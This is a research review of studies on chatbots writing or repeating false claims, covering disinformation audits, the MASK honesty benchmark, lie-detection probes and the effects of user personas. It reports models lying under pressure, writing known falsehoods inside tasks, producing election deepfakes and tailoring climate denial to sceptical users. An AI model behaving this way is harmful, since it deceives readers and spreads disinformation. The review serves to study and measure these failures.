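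In one test, Claude repeated false claims less often when asked to write text than when asked questions. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) tested the free version in late April 2026 on ten false claims spread by Russian sources and ten spread by Iranian ones. Claude repeated the claim in 7 of 40 answers to neutral and leading questions and in 2 of 20 responses to malign prompts. In one of those two responses, the claim was one Claude had also accepted when asked a leading question, and it cited the same Pravda site both times. Claude seems to have been mistaken about that claim rather than to have ignored what it knew in order to write the text.

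| Chatbot | False answers to neutral and leading questions | False texts in response to malign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Le Chat, English | 7 of 20 (35%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Le Chat, French | 8 of 20 (40%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live | 8 of 80 (10%) | 19 of 40 (48%) |
| Alexa+ | 0 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude | 7 of 40 (18%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

Each test used different claims, so the table can't be used to rank the chatbots. Within rows, the difference between answering questions and writing text on request is large for three products and absent for two, Alexa+ and Claude. A general explanation based on how language models work would have to account for those two, which suggests that developers' choices have a strong effect. Developers have released newer models since these tests.

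### NewsGuard's monitor from 2024 to 2026

NewsGuard's regular monitor covers more chatbots over a longer period, but its published averages combine the three prompt styles.

| Edition | False claims | Non-responses | Debunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | Not announced | Not announced |

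The August figures come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and the July figures from its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). NewsGuard also announced an edition for May 2026 but did not give an overall rate. Over the first year, both false claims and debunks became more common as chatbots stopped declining to respond.

The jump from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025 probably happened more because NewsGuard used a new set of ten claims than because the chatbots got worse. In June, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots, in neutral wording, whether flight data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran, and six said yes. A British newspaper and an Australian news site had already published the story.

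Statisticians allow for answers that cluster around the same claims by working out how many independent answers the sample is worth:

effective answers = n / ( 1 + (m − 1) × ρ )

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number about each claim, and ρ measures how alike the answers about one claim are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Ten chatbots with 30 prompts each give 300 answers, 30 per claim. NewsGuard doesn't publish ρ. If it were 0.1, the 300 answers would be equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the rise from 18% to 35% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If it were 0.2, they would be equivalent to only 44, and the margin would be about 18 points, slightly more than the rise. The near-doubling is probably real, but it is much less certain than it would be with 300 independent answers.

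The average is also weak evidence about requests for text. A failure rate of 35% means that 105 of the 300 responses were false, and 100 of the 300 prompts were malign. The chatbots could have written false text for all 100 malign prompts and given only five false answers to the 200 questions, or they could have failed equally often on all three prompt styles. The gap between questions and requests for text would be enormous in the first case and zero in the second. Non-responses had fallen to zero in August 2025, so every malign prompt must have led to either a debunk or a false text, but this narrows the possibilities only a little.

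Chatbots can also repeat falsehoods at high rates without being asked to write a text. In July 2026, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods for *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*. In response to neutral and leading questions alone, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. They did worse on claims about Taiwan, which few international media cover, than on claims about the West. On claims like those about Taiwan, chatbots often give no accurate answer that could carry over to requests for text.

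### Election falsehoods in words and pictures

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, studied how chatbots handle both factual questions and requests for text in its August 2026 brief, *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* The researchers put false claims to six chatbots, drawing on the profiles and social media posts of election deniers. All six declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). NPR likewise found that chatbots did well on questions about falsehoods spread by foreign states.

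The details were less reliable than the verdicts. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to the brief, as quoted in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Claude, for example, correctly explained why one bribed election worker couldn't rig a vote, but wrongly said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

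The researchers then asked for deceptive material to support the same kinds of conspiracy theory, and every tool they tested produced convincing false images, video or audio. Most chatbots also failed to recognise fakes as AI-generated, including some of their own. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) describes a repeat of the tests on six image generators in October, in which only one company showed real improvement in safety. Ahmed reports that ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons, while Meta AI made a false image that it had refused to make in April.

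This contrast is weak evidence about columns and notices, because making a picture often involves a separate model with its own safeguards. A chatbot's refutation of a claim and its fake photograph can therefore come from different models. The study's evidence about text is more mixed. Lawrence Norden, one of the authors, told Hendrix that all the major chatbots gave advice on making the material convincing, but most refused to write a hundred requests for deceptive images and other media. Grok was the exception, writing the requests despite warning that some of the material could lead to civil unrest. Both the wording view and the weighing of harms would predict the refusals, because the task was openly deceptive and on a large scale.

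### The 22 July audit

A Norwegian audit found nearly the opposite of NewsGuard's pattern. *Norway's deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots* (Vatndal, Setty and Jacob, 2026) describes a test by Factiverse, which makes fact-checking software, and Revontulet, an intelligence firm that tracks extremism. The test covered the attacks of 22 July 2011, in which a far-right extremist killed 77 people in Oslo and on the island of Utøya. Revontulet's analysts wrote 104 prompts each in Norwegian and English, ranging from neutral questions to role-play and questions with false premises. Factiverse ran them on nine models and collected 5,616 responses, which works out to three per prompt for each model.

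Accuracy ranged from 64% to 96%, with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at the top and models from OpenAI, xAI and Meta at the bottom. The models refused blunt writing requests, such as one for a tribute to the attacker, far more reliably than they detected conspiratorial assumptions in ordinary-looking questions. This would be expected if refusal depends on a narrow signal of harm, because a tribute to a mass murderer is plainly harmful and a question with a mistaken detail is not. Several models also refused to write an extremist slogan but produced the same words when the task took another form, which is hard to explain as a considered judgement about harm.

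The researchers also describe a pattern they call "reject-then-launder", in which a chatbot dismisses a conspiracy theory, then credits the "legitimate concerns" behind it later in the same response. A grader who looks only for a refutation would pass such an answer. In the Pellworth case, the chatbot would say that the lamps don't cause hair loss, then praise residents for seeing what the council's experts had missed. So accuracy in one part of an answer may not carry over to the rest, even when the task stays the same.

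Two AI models, Grok and one from OpenAI, graded the responses, and the accuracy figures depend heavily on which grader is used. Grok was more lenient, and the two graders' results differed by as much as 17 percentage points. That is more than half the gap between the best and worst chatbots, so the choice of grader could easily change the order of those in the middle. Both graders came from companies whose own models were in the test, although those models ranked near the bottom. People reviewed the prompts with the highest failure rates and 989 claims picked out by Factiverse's software, but not every response. The two firms behind the test also have a commercial interest in the subject, since they sell tools and services against disinformation and extremism.

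### What a decisive test would need

A better test would put each claim to a current model as a neutral question, a leading question, an ordinary writing request and an openly deceptive one, and count only the claims that the model rejects when asked neutrally. Testers would have to send all the requests on the same day, because answers about fresh rumours change quickly. In late October 2026, three Google and Microsoft tools repeated a new false allegation about a Senate candidate when NewsGuard asked about it. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes a later test in which the tools cited fact-checkers who had since debunked the claim. If someone had tested questions on the later date and requests for text on the earlier one, this change would have looked like a gap between how the tools answer questions and what they write on request.

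The claims should cover many subjects and several levels of harm, from street lamps to medicines. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 claims, and to within 5 points about 384:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

Running each request three times would show how consistent the model is, but it doesn't replace testing new claims. With 384 claims, four requests and three runs, each model would produce 4,608 responses, fewer than the Norwegian team collected from nine models together. If two people each spent two minutes on every response, grading would take them about 307 hours combined per model. That is expensive but feasible for a research institute or a developer.

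Graders should not know which model wrote a response. They should record refusals, corrections inside the requested text, corrections alongside it and compliance separately, because the failure rate depends on which of these count as failures. An earlier NewsGuard audit, summarised in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, counted 152 false responses out of 570, plus 29 that repeated the false claim with a disclaimer. The failure rate is 27% without those 29 and 32% with them. Testers should also ask for one-sided texts that contain only true claims, because otherwise a chatbot could get a perfect score by refusing every request.

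Researchers could request the same false claim in ordinary and openly deceptive terms to test whether models are following the task or reacting to the wording. Comparing mild claims with dangerous ones would show whether the potential for harm affects what models write. The sceptics would be right if models, when given ordinary writing requests, seldom asserted claims they had rejected when answering questions.

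## Whether the model registers that a claim is false while it writes

A chatbot that puts the Pellworth rumour into a column may lack accurate information about the lamps, or it may have it and leave it out. Web search and newer training data can supply missing information, but they help much less when the model already answers correctly if asked. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by comparing a model's texts with its answers to direct questions, and by looking for signs that its internal activity differs between true and false claims.

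### The same claims with and without a task

Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They gave eight models the same false claims, both on their own and inside work requests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 300 claims, and the researchers reviewed each one by hand. The claims cover 21 subjects and include wrong dates, invented events, achievements credited to the wrong person and product versions that don't exist. One request is to summarize the speech Einstein gave on winning the Nobel Prize for relativity, but he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect.

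A claim "alone" is therefore a leading question in this study. It is a request for a summary, an explanation or a comparison, worded as if the false detail were true. The task version keeps that wording and adds the work instructions around it.

| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected alone and never fully accepted in up to ten task versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
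| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The last column is strict, because one fully false text among the ten versions counts against the model. In a separate test with a single task version of each claim, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30.0% of the claims and accepted another 5.3% with some hedging. Full acceptance was 60.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 58.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, 50.0% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 4.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeated chances explain much of the difference between the two tests. If each version had an independent probability p of producing a false text, the probability of at least one in ten would be

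1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This gives 97% for GPT-5.1 and 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5.1 actually lost 90% of its corrections and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%. GPT-5.1 must often have corrected a claim in one work request and accepted the same claim in another, which is hard to explain if it lacked the information.

Lack of room doesn't explain the missing corrections either. Gemini 3 Flash fully accepted 29.3% of the claims when the request set a limit of 50 words, 39.5% with a limit of 3,000 words and 14.7% with no limit. A correction fits easily in 3,000 words, so the limit probably matters because it makes the request look more like an assignment. GPT-5.1 and Grok did somewhat better with long limits than with short ones.

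GPT-5.1 also began correcting claims again when a request looked suspicious. It fully accepted 90.0% of the claims under the most insistent of the ordinary-looking requests, but only 38.0% when the request openly told it to set its safety rules aside. The claims were the same, so the information needed to correct them was probably available both times. However, some of the corrections may have been plain refusals, since the researchers count refusals as corrections.

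### Drug names

In *When helpfulness backfires*, a study of medical advice, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a fact that is easier to check. Many drugs have both a brand name and a generic name, as Tylenol and acetaminophen do. The researchers chose five models that had matched such names almost perfectly in the group's earlier work. They asked each model for a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead.

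GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but only 21 times. When the request told the models to recall how the two names were related and allowed them to refuse, GPT-4 and GPT-4o declined and explained the mistake for 47 of the 50 drugs. These two models clearly had the fact but had not applied it to the letter.

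A model could match the names and still treat the letter's false warning as plausible, because a manufacturing fault can make one company's version of a drug unsafe. The researchers used real safety recalls as examples of requests that models should fulfil. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

### Comparing answers under pressure with neutral answers

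*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turned this comparison into a general test of honesty. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a statement with one checkable detail and a request that gives the model a reason to misstate that detail. Some requests ask for disinformation, and others ask the model to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood. The researchers also ask the model about the detail three times in neutral terms. If the answer is yes or no, they add two indirect questions to check whether the model's other answers are consistent with it.

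For Pellworth, this would mean asking three times whether the lamps cause hair loss, then perhaps asking whether a man worried about going bald should avoid the high street after dark. If all the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. They then compare that belief with the column:

- if the two differ, the model has lied, by the test's definition
- if the neutral answers contradict one another, the model has no belief on the matter and can't have lied
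- if the belief is wrong but the column matches it, the model is honest and inaccurate.

Only the last two outcomes call for better information. In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. The trend in lying arose partly because small models often had no consistent belief to contradict, but a weaker trend remained when the researchers left those cases out. Newer models have replaced all of these models, so the method is now more useful than the rates.

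The test excludes obvious role-play and fiction, and also requests that offer new evidence, which might reasonably change a model's answer. It assumes an intent to deceive based on the scenario, without measuring it. A column that the user will sign may count as a lie under this definition even though, as defenders of one-sided writing point out, it is not a sincere assertion.

Neutral questions in a separate conversation can't show what was happening while the model wrote. The researchers got slightly more direct evidence by asking GPT-4o, right after its answers, whether its last response had been honest, a question meant to remove the pressure. Its replies agreed with the test's result in 83.6% of the clear cases. GPT-4o could usually identify its false statements afterwards, but it may have recognised them only when asked.

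### Inside Qwen3.5-9B

Chen and colleagues took the 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected when they appeared alone but accepted inside a task, and compared the model's internal activity in the two conditions. The model processes text through 32 successive layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes information the model has computed about that token and the text before it.

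The researchers first compared the model's hidden states at the tokens of the false claim with and without the task. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was above 0.99 at every layer, so the model represented the claim almost identically in both cases.

They then measured how unexpected the model found the claim. Perplexity does this by averaging over the claim's n tokens:

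perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token) )

Here p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token before it appeared. If the model gave every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Claims that had high perplexity on their own also tended to have high perplexity inside a task, with a correlation of 0.96. For entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens, the correlation was 0.90.

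Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one, did change. The researchers measured how much attention the last token of the request gave to the false claim, adjusting for the length of the request. In the earlier layers, the claim received about 0.6 times as much attention inside a task as it did alone, and in later layers it received 2 to 2.3 times as much.

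The model uses the hidden state of that last token to choose the first token of its answer. In layers 3 to 7, these states looked much the same whether the model was about to correct the claim or accept it. They separated most clearly in layers 11 to 23. The researchers concluded that the model registers the error, but the task draws attention away from it in the layers where the response takes shape. The model is already set to comply by the time attention returns to the claim.

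### How far the measurements support this

The similarity of the hidden states is weaker evidence than it looks. A model like Qwen reads from left to right, so its activity at one token can depend only on the text before it. In the researchers' examples, the purpose of the work comes before the claim, while the format, length and instruction to stick to the task come after it. Those later instructions caused most of the lost corrections, but they cannot affect how the model represents the claim. The purpose alone raised full acceptance by only 0.4 percentage points on average across six models. The hidden states would therefore be nearly identical even if the model did not register that the claim was false.

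The perplexity result has the same weakness, and it also lacks a comparison with true claims. Equal perplexity in both conditions doesn't show that the error raised perplexity. To test that, the researchers would have to give the model the same sentence with the right date and with the wrong one, and see whether it assigned the wrong date a lower probability.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for a small model trained on Classical Chinese. Perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, yet the model did not express more doubt about the invented ones. The same difference appeared in six of the eight models tested, but not in the two smallest Japanese ones. This is better evidence that a model can register that a claim is false without expressing doubt, although unusual wording can also raise perplexity.

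The attention and last-token results also have a simpler explanation. When a request contains only the claim, the model has little else to attend to, whereas a task request also contains instructions. The two requests also end differently, so their last hidden states should differ whatever the model is about to do. A fairer test would compare task requests that ended in a correction with task requests that ended in acceptance. Such a test is possible because Qwen still corrected 157 of the 291 claims that it had corrected when they were presented alone. The researchers also steered the model's activity, which made some of the corrections return and is more direct evidence about cause.

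All of these measurements come from just before Qwen produced its first token, so they show how the model processed the request but not what happened as it wrote the answer.

### When a character holds the false belief

In studies of role-play, researchers examine a model's internal activity just after a character has made a false statement. They use probes, simple formulas they fit to a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. If a probe still classifies the character's statement as false, the activity still contains some information about the truth during the role-play.

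Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play historical figures barely moved such a measure, and they also tried stronger methods. On their scale, 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the score of the character's outdated beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers challenged these beliefs, the trained model defended 14% of them, compared with 65% of the true statements it had made. It often retracted the false belief while continuing to speak in character.

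A more thorough kind of character training raised the probe's score for outdated beliefs by about 0.12, and the model then defended 62% of them. A chatbot told to play a barber in one line of a request may therefore differ from one that a company has trained to be a barber. However, the researchers placed the false statements in the user's message, so the probe scored sentences the model had read rather than sentences it had written.

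Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by using the models' own answers. They had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They then tested eight earlier detectors on 8,916 answers, half from the characters and half from the ordinary assistant. Each detector's score was how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

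Most of the detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true one followed an instruction to be helpful, so a detector could score well just by distinguishing the two instructions. When the researchers put both answers after the same character instruction, one detector fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44.

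A further test showed that many of the detectors were tracking whether an answer followed the instructions, not whether it was true. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets, and the researchers supplied either the right sum in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier detectors scored below chance on such items, favouring the wrong answer in square brackets. In the Pellworth comedy, a detector like this might rate the barber's claim as true because the user asked for him to blame the lamps.

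The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, including examples in which the model had been told to answer wrongly. It scored 0.98 on Llama whether or not the answers shared an instruction, and at least 0.90 on all three models. This is good evidence that the assistant's usual answer can still be read from the model's activity when a character contradicts it. But the probe reads that activity at the marker that closes the answer, so it shows only that the truth is detectable once the false sentence is complete. The questions also concerned very well-known facts, such as the shape of the Earth, and the researchers kept only those the models normally answered correctly.

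### When the words are identical

A probe can also respond to a sentence's wording instead of its truth. Al Zami and colleagues controlled for this with cases in which an honest answer and a lie used the same words. Llama 3.3 70B wrote "I do not know the answer" 190 times. In 78 of those cases it had answered the question correctly elsewhere, so the denial was a lie. In the other 112 it had not.

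The researchers tested a detector based on the difference between the model's average activity in deceptive roles and in honest ones. It scored 0.72 on these answers, no better than the best of 1,000 random directions. A similar detector, built from roles that deny what they know, flagged 88% of the lies in the wider set of answers but also 95% of the honest denials, because it was detecting denials in general.

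They had more success with a direction that ignored roles:

knowledge direction = average activity after questions the model can answer − average activity after questions nobody can answer

The researchers put the same denial after every question, so differences in wording could not affect the result. This direction scored 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral, clearly above the random directions, but it was barely above them on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. Because the researchers averaged activity over the whole answer, this test comes closer than any of the other studies to measuring what the model knows while it writes. However, the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the subject of the question. Every detector they tried caught fewer than half of the lies when set to flag only 1% of honest answers.

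### Information that can be read but isn't used

Even a reliable probe shows only that the information is present in the model. The probe is trained separately, and the model may not use that information when it writes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 messages from patients to Qwen 2.5 7B, 144 of which described a hazard. The model flagged 65 of the 144 (45%), while a probe trained on its internal activity separated the hazards from the harmless messages with a score of 0.98.

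The researchers describe this as a gap between knowledge and action, but some of the probe's success may come from telling messages invented for the study from real ones. One doctor wrote the 200 invented messages, of which 132 were hazards. The other 200 messages were real, and only 12 were hazards. Someone who called every invented message hazardous and every real one harmless would score about 0.83 without any medical knowledge, though the probe scored higher. Moving the model's activity in a direction associated with detecting hazards led it to catch at most 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, which suggests that much of what the probe could read played little part in the model's decision.

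Knowledge that seems hidden inside a model can sometimes be detected from its output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that always answered yes when asked whether something was valid, but its preference for yes over no was stronger for valid cases than for invalid ones. Requiring a stronger preference before counting the answer as yes raised its accuracy to 81%, without examining the model's internals. A chatbot's habit of accepting what it is given could work similarly, with a false claim making acceptance less likely, but not by enough to change the text.

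### Claims the model may not know

The argument that a model knows a claim is false but doesn't use that knowledge is weakest for recent and obscure claims. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B most often accepted claims about nonexistent product versions (68%) and least often accepted achievements credited to the wrong person (28%). A model can learn from its training data who discovered something, but not whether a company has released a new product since that data was collected. The researchers also counted a response as a correction if it stated that the claim couldn't be verified. Some of the model's corrections of claims presented alone may therefore have expressed caution rather than knowledge, and that caution disappeared when the claims were part of a task.

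Some models get such claims wrong even without a writing task. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a model that runs on the user's own device, using 110 questions with false premises, such as ones about things that don't exist. The model invented an answer to 69% of them. The rate was 43 percentage points lower for a comparable Gemma model and 56 points lower for a Llama model. If the on-device model repeated one of its invented answers in a column, the writing task would not have suppressed a correct answer, because the model gave none when asked directly.

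A model may also fail to check for a problem it could detect. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of an arithmetic problem that asks for a total in dollars but contains no prices. When the request added only that the seller was born in Ohio, the model answered that the total couldn't be determined. When it added an invented price of $3, the model multiplied it by 14 and answered $42. The model could reasonably have treated the price as a supposition, but with other texts it sometimes attributed the invented figure to the source passage. It seems to have checked whether it had enough information to finish, but not where the information came from. The claim about bats in the Pellworth church tower could get into a column the same way, because it fills a gap in the argument and nothing prompts the model to check who counted them.

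Researchers could test whether the model lacks information by adding that information to the request. They would ask for the same anti-lamp column twice, the second time attaching an engineer's report that rules out any effect on hair, without asking the model to check anything. If the hair-loss claim disappeared from the second column, the model had probably lacked the information or been unsure of it. If the claim stayed, more information of that kind wouldn't solve the problem.

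## How much role-play and a stated identity such as "concerned citizen" change the response

An engineer's report gives a chatbot new facts about the Pellworth lamps. A user can also change a request without adding facts, by changing who is asking, who is supposed to be speaking or how worried the message sounds. Audits often change several of these at once, along with the task, so nobody can tell which change raised the failure rate.

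A role, such as the Pellworth barber, is given to the chatbot and lets it use a voice that isn't its own, while an identity describes the user. A man who mentions that he lives on the high street gives the chatbot grounds to guess what he believes and to assume that he means well, even though he hasn't asked it to pretend anything. Tone is separate from both, since anyone can write about the lamps calmly or in alarm. Alarm on behalf of the neighbours makes a request seem protective, like a request for a warning that a helpful assistant ought to write.

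Researchers add to the confusion by using "persona" for several things, including the user, the character the chatbot plays and the reader a text is meant for. Audits also vary the type of request along with the type of user. In NewsGuard's audits, curious citizens ask questions and malign actors ask for texts, so comparing the two can't show how a chatbot would treat a curious citizen who wanted an article. The Norwegian audit about the 22 July attacks similarly combined role-play and false premises in one set of prompts.

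### What "concerned citizen" could add

No published test seems to isolate the effect of "concerned citizen" wording by giving a chatbot the same writing task twice, once from a self-described concerned citizen and once from a user who gives no self-description. Any figure for that effect would therefore be a guess. The available studies measure parts of the effect or closely related ones.

"Concerned citizen" suggests that the user is an ordinary member of the public who is worried, probably believes the claim and wants to protect other people. A model that looks for signs of malice should be less likely to refuse such a user, and a sycophantic model could be more likely to agree with him. But his worry is also a reason to correct the claim. A man worried about his hair would benefit from hearing that the lamps are harmless, while a student who needs 400 words for a debate doesn't need that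 reassurance. The phrase might therefore lead to both fewer refusals and more corrections, and a test that reported only an overall failure rate could miss both changes.

The effect on refusals probably also depends on the claim. Few chatbots would refuse to write a notice about street lamps for anyone, so sounding well-meaning can't make much difference there. It could matter more for a notice telling parents that a safe medicine is poisonous, which a chatbot might otherwise refuse to write.

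### Who the user claims to be

The most detailed measurements of how a user's stated identity affects responses concern factual questions. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put short self-descriptions before questions with one right answer, so the descriptions should have made no difference. The invented users included sceptics who wanted documents for everything, people who believed whatever they read, and conspiracy theorists. The table gives the share of correct answers from two Claude models on fairly easy trivia and on a harder set of obscure facts.

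| User | Claude 3 Sonnet, trivia | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trivia | Claude 3 Sonnet, obscure facts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 87.6% | 92.8% | 12.2% | 31.5% |
| Sceptical | 78.3% | 91.2% | 4.7% | 16.0% |
| Credulous | 49.4% | 92.3% | 1.7% | 14.5% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 42.0% | 92.4% | 3.6% | 30.1% |

The older model lost up to half of its correct trivia answers, while the newer one lost almost none. But on obscure facts, the newer model still lost about half of its correct answers when the user was sceptical or credulous. Agreement with the user can't easily explain this, because agreeing with a doubter and agreeing with a believer should affect the answers differently. Claimed expertise had little effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered between 27.7% and 30.3% of the obscure questions correctly for users ranging from school students to established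 specialists, which fits Seo and colleagues' finding that claims of status hardly matter.

When a user's self-description stops a model from answering correctly, the model often withholds the answer rather than giving a false one. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which a randomly chosen self-description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them the model claimed not to know, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to that user. One user, who said he was a skilled safecracker, asked which country calls its parliament the Vouli. The model declined to help with anything illegal, though it had answered "Greece" when the question came without a description.

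In 35 cases, the model took on the user's identity as its own. When an orthodontist asked about a river, it replied that, as an orthodontist, it knew mainly about dentistry. The model can thus adopt a user's identity as a role without being asked to, so a Pellworth barber who mentions his trade before requesting a notice might get one written in a barber's voice.

A developer's hidden instructions can reduce these effects. Randomly chosen identities changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on obscure facts by 22% of its original value without an instruction to be an objective question-answering assistant, and by 0.3% with it. The researchers also used this instruction for the results in the table. All of these models are now old, and none of the tests involved writing a notice or a column.

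*AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), by the campaign group Global Witness, describes a test that did include writing. Investigators introduced themselves to ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI as one of two users. The mainstream user liked scientists, accepted vaccines and trusted established media. The sceptical user disliked scientists, thought vaccines were dangerous and preferred online influencers. Neither introduction mentioned the climate. Both users then made the same seven requests, including two for social media posts about the climate and the COP30 climate conference.

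Grok's answers differed most between the two users. It gave the mainstream user reasonable information, but it cast doubt on the climate crisis when answering the sceptical user and recommended people known for spreading climate misinformation. It also drafted a post for him with a hashtag calling climate change a scam, and offered to make its posts angrier. ChatGPT also recommended some climate sceptics to the sceptical user, but it warned him about them and pointed out the scientific consensus. When it drafted posts, it said it would keep them accurate. Meta AI gave both users much the same information.

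Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation* (2025) is good evidence that a chatbot can infer an unstated belief from other things a user has said, and that chatbots differ in what they do with it. It reports examples rather than rates, so it doesn't give an effect size. It also didn't test a user without a description, so Grok's answers may have become worse for the sceptic, better for the mainstream user, or both. The users' introductions included a preference for certain sources, so when the sceptic asked whom he could trust, a list of influencers was partly what he had requested. Campaigners quoted in the report argued that chatbots should be able to tailor information to users without endorsing misleading claims. ChatGPT partly did this by adding warnings.

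### Saying what one believes

A user who writes as a concerned citizen usually reveals a belief as well as an identity. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) studied how the wording of a belief affects the reply. They gave ten open models 1,000 statements, half of them false, each presented as something the user believed, and asked whether the user believed it. If a Pellworth resident writes that he believes the lamps cause hair loss and asks whether he believes it, the right answer is yes, even if the lamps don't cause hair loss.

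With the verb "believe", the models' accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. Across 18 ways of expressing a belief, the gap ranged from 50 points for "I vaguely remember" to −14 for "I seriously doubt", where the models did better on false statements. Stated confidence made little difference below 100%. At 100%, the accuracy of the five largest models on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points.

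The main reason was that the models checked whether the claim was true instead of answering the question about the user. In a sample of their written reasoning, 43% of the examples mainly did this. When the statement was false, the models answered correctly in 25% of those examples, compared with 76% of the others. For four common expressions of belief, changing the instructions about fact-checking moved average accuracy on false statements from 37% to 81%, so the models could often do the task but mistook it for another.

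A model that tells the resident "no, the lamps are harmless" fails this test but corrects the rumour. The results therefore don't measure agreement with false claims. If anything, they suggest that stating a false belief can prompt a correction, which is the reverse of sycophancy. That would help a concerned citizen who asks a question but might not help one who asks for a notice, because Chen and colleagues found that models stop making many such corrections when given a writing task. None of the 18 expressions conveyed worry, so the study can't show whether "I'm worried that" has the same effect as "I believe that".

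An older audit gives a weak hint in the same direction. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chatbots on nine conspiracy theories, with questions in the style of a "casually curious" user. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of replies to leading questions and 73% of replies to neutral ones, and expressed empathy in 10% and 7% respectively. If half of the roughly 630 replies were to leading questions, the five-point difference in countering would have a margin of error of about seven points, so it could easily be chance.

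The audit can't show how the user's casual curiosity affected the replies, because it used the same curious user with every chatbot. FitzGerald and colleagues collected the replies in late 2024, from models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash that developers have long since replaced. Le Chat's much worse results on leading questions in 2026 also show that chatbots don't reliably correct a false belief when a user reveals it.

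### Who the text is for

A request can also specify the reader, which is separate from the chatbot's role and the user's identity. The Pellworth notice might be for pensioners, parents or people who already distrust the council. Researchers have measured the effect of specifying a reader on writing tasks, but they have rarely done this for the user's identity.

In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024), Zugecova, Macko and colleagues asked six models to write 2,268 news articles supporting six false narratives. A third of the requests named no audience, a third named a group such as students or seniors, and a third also described the group in detail. The paper gives refusal rates of 5.2%, 4.5% and 3.5%, respectively. These appear to be shares of all 2,268 requests, since they add up to the overall refusal rate of about 13%. Within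 each third, the rates would be about 16%, 13.5% and 10.5%.

Google's Gemma 2 produced more than four-fifths of the refusals, and several of the other models almost never refused, whether or not the request named an audience, so the result is weak evidence about models in general. Zugecova and colleagues also caution that the fall might have another explanation, such as the length of the request, since describing an audience makes it longer.

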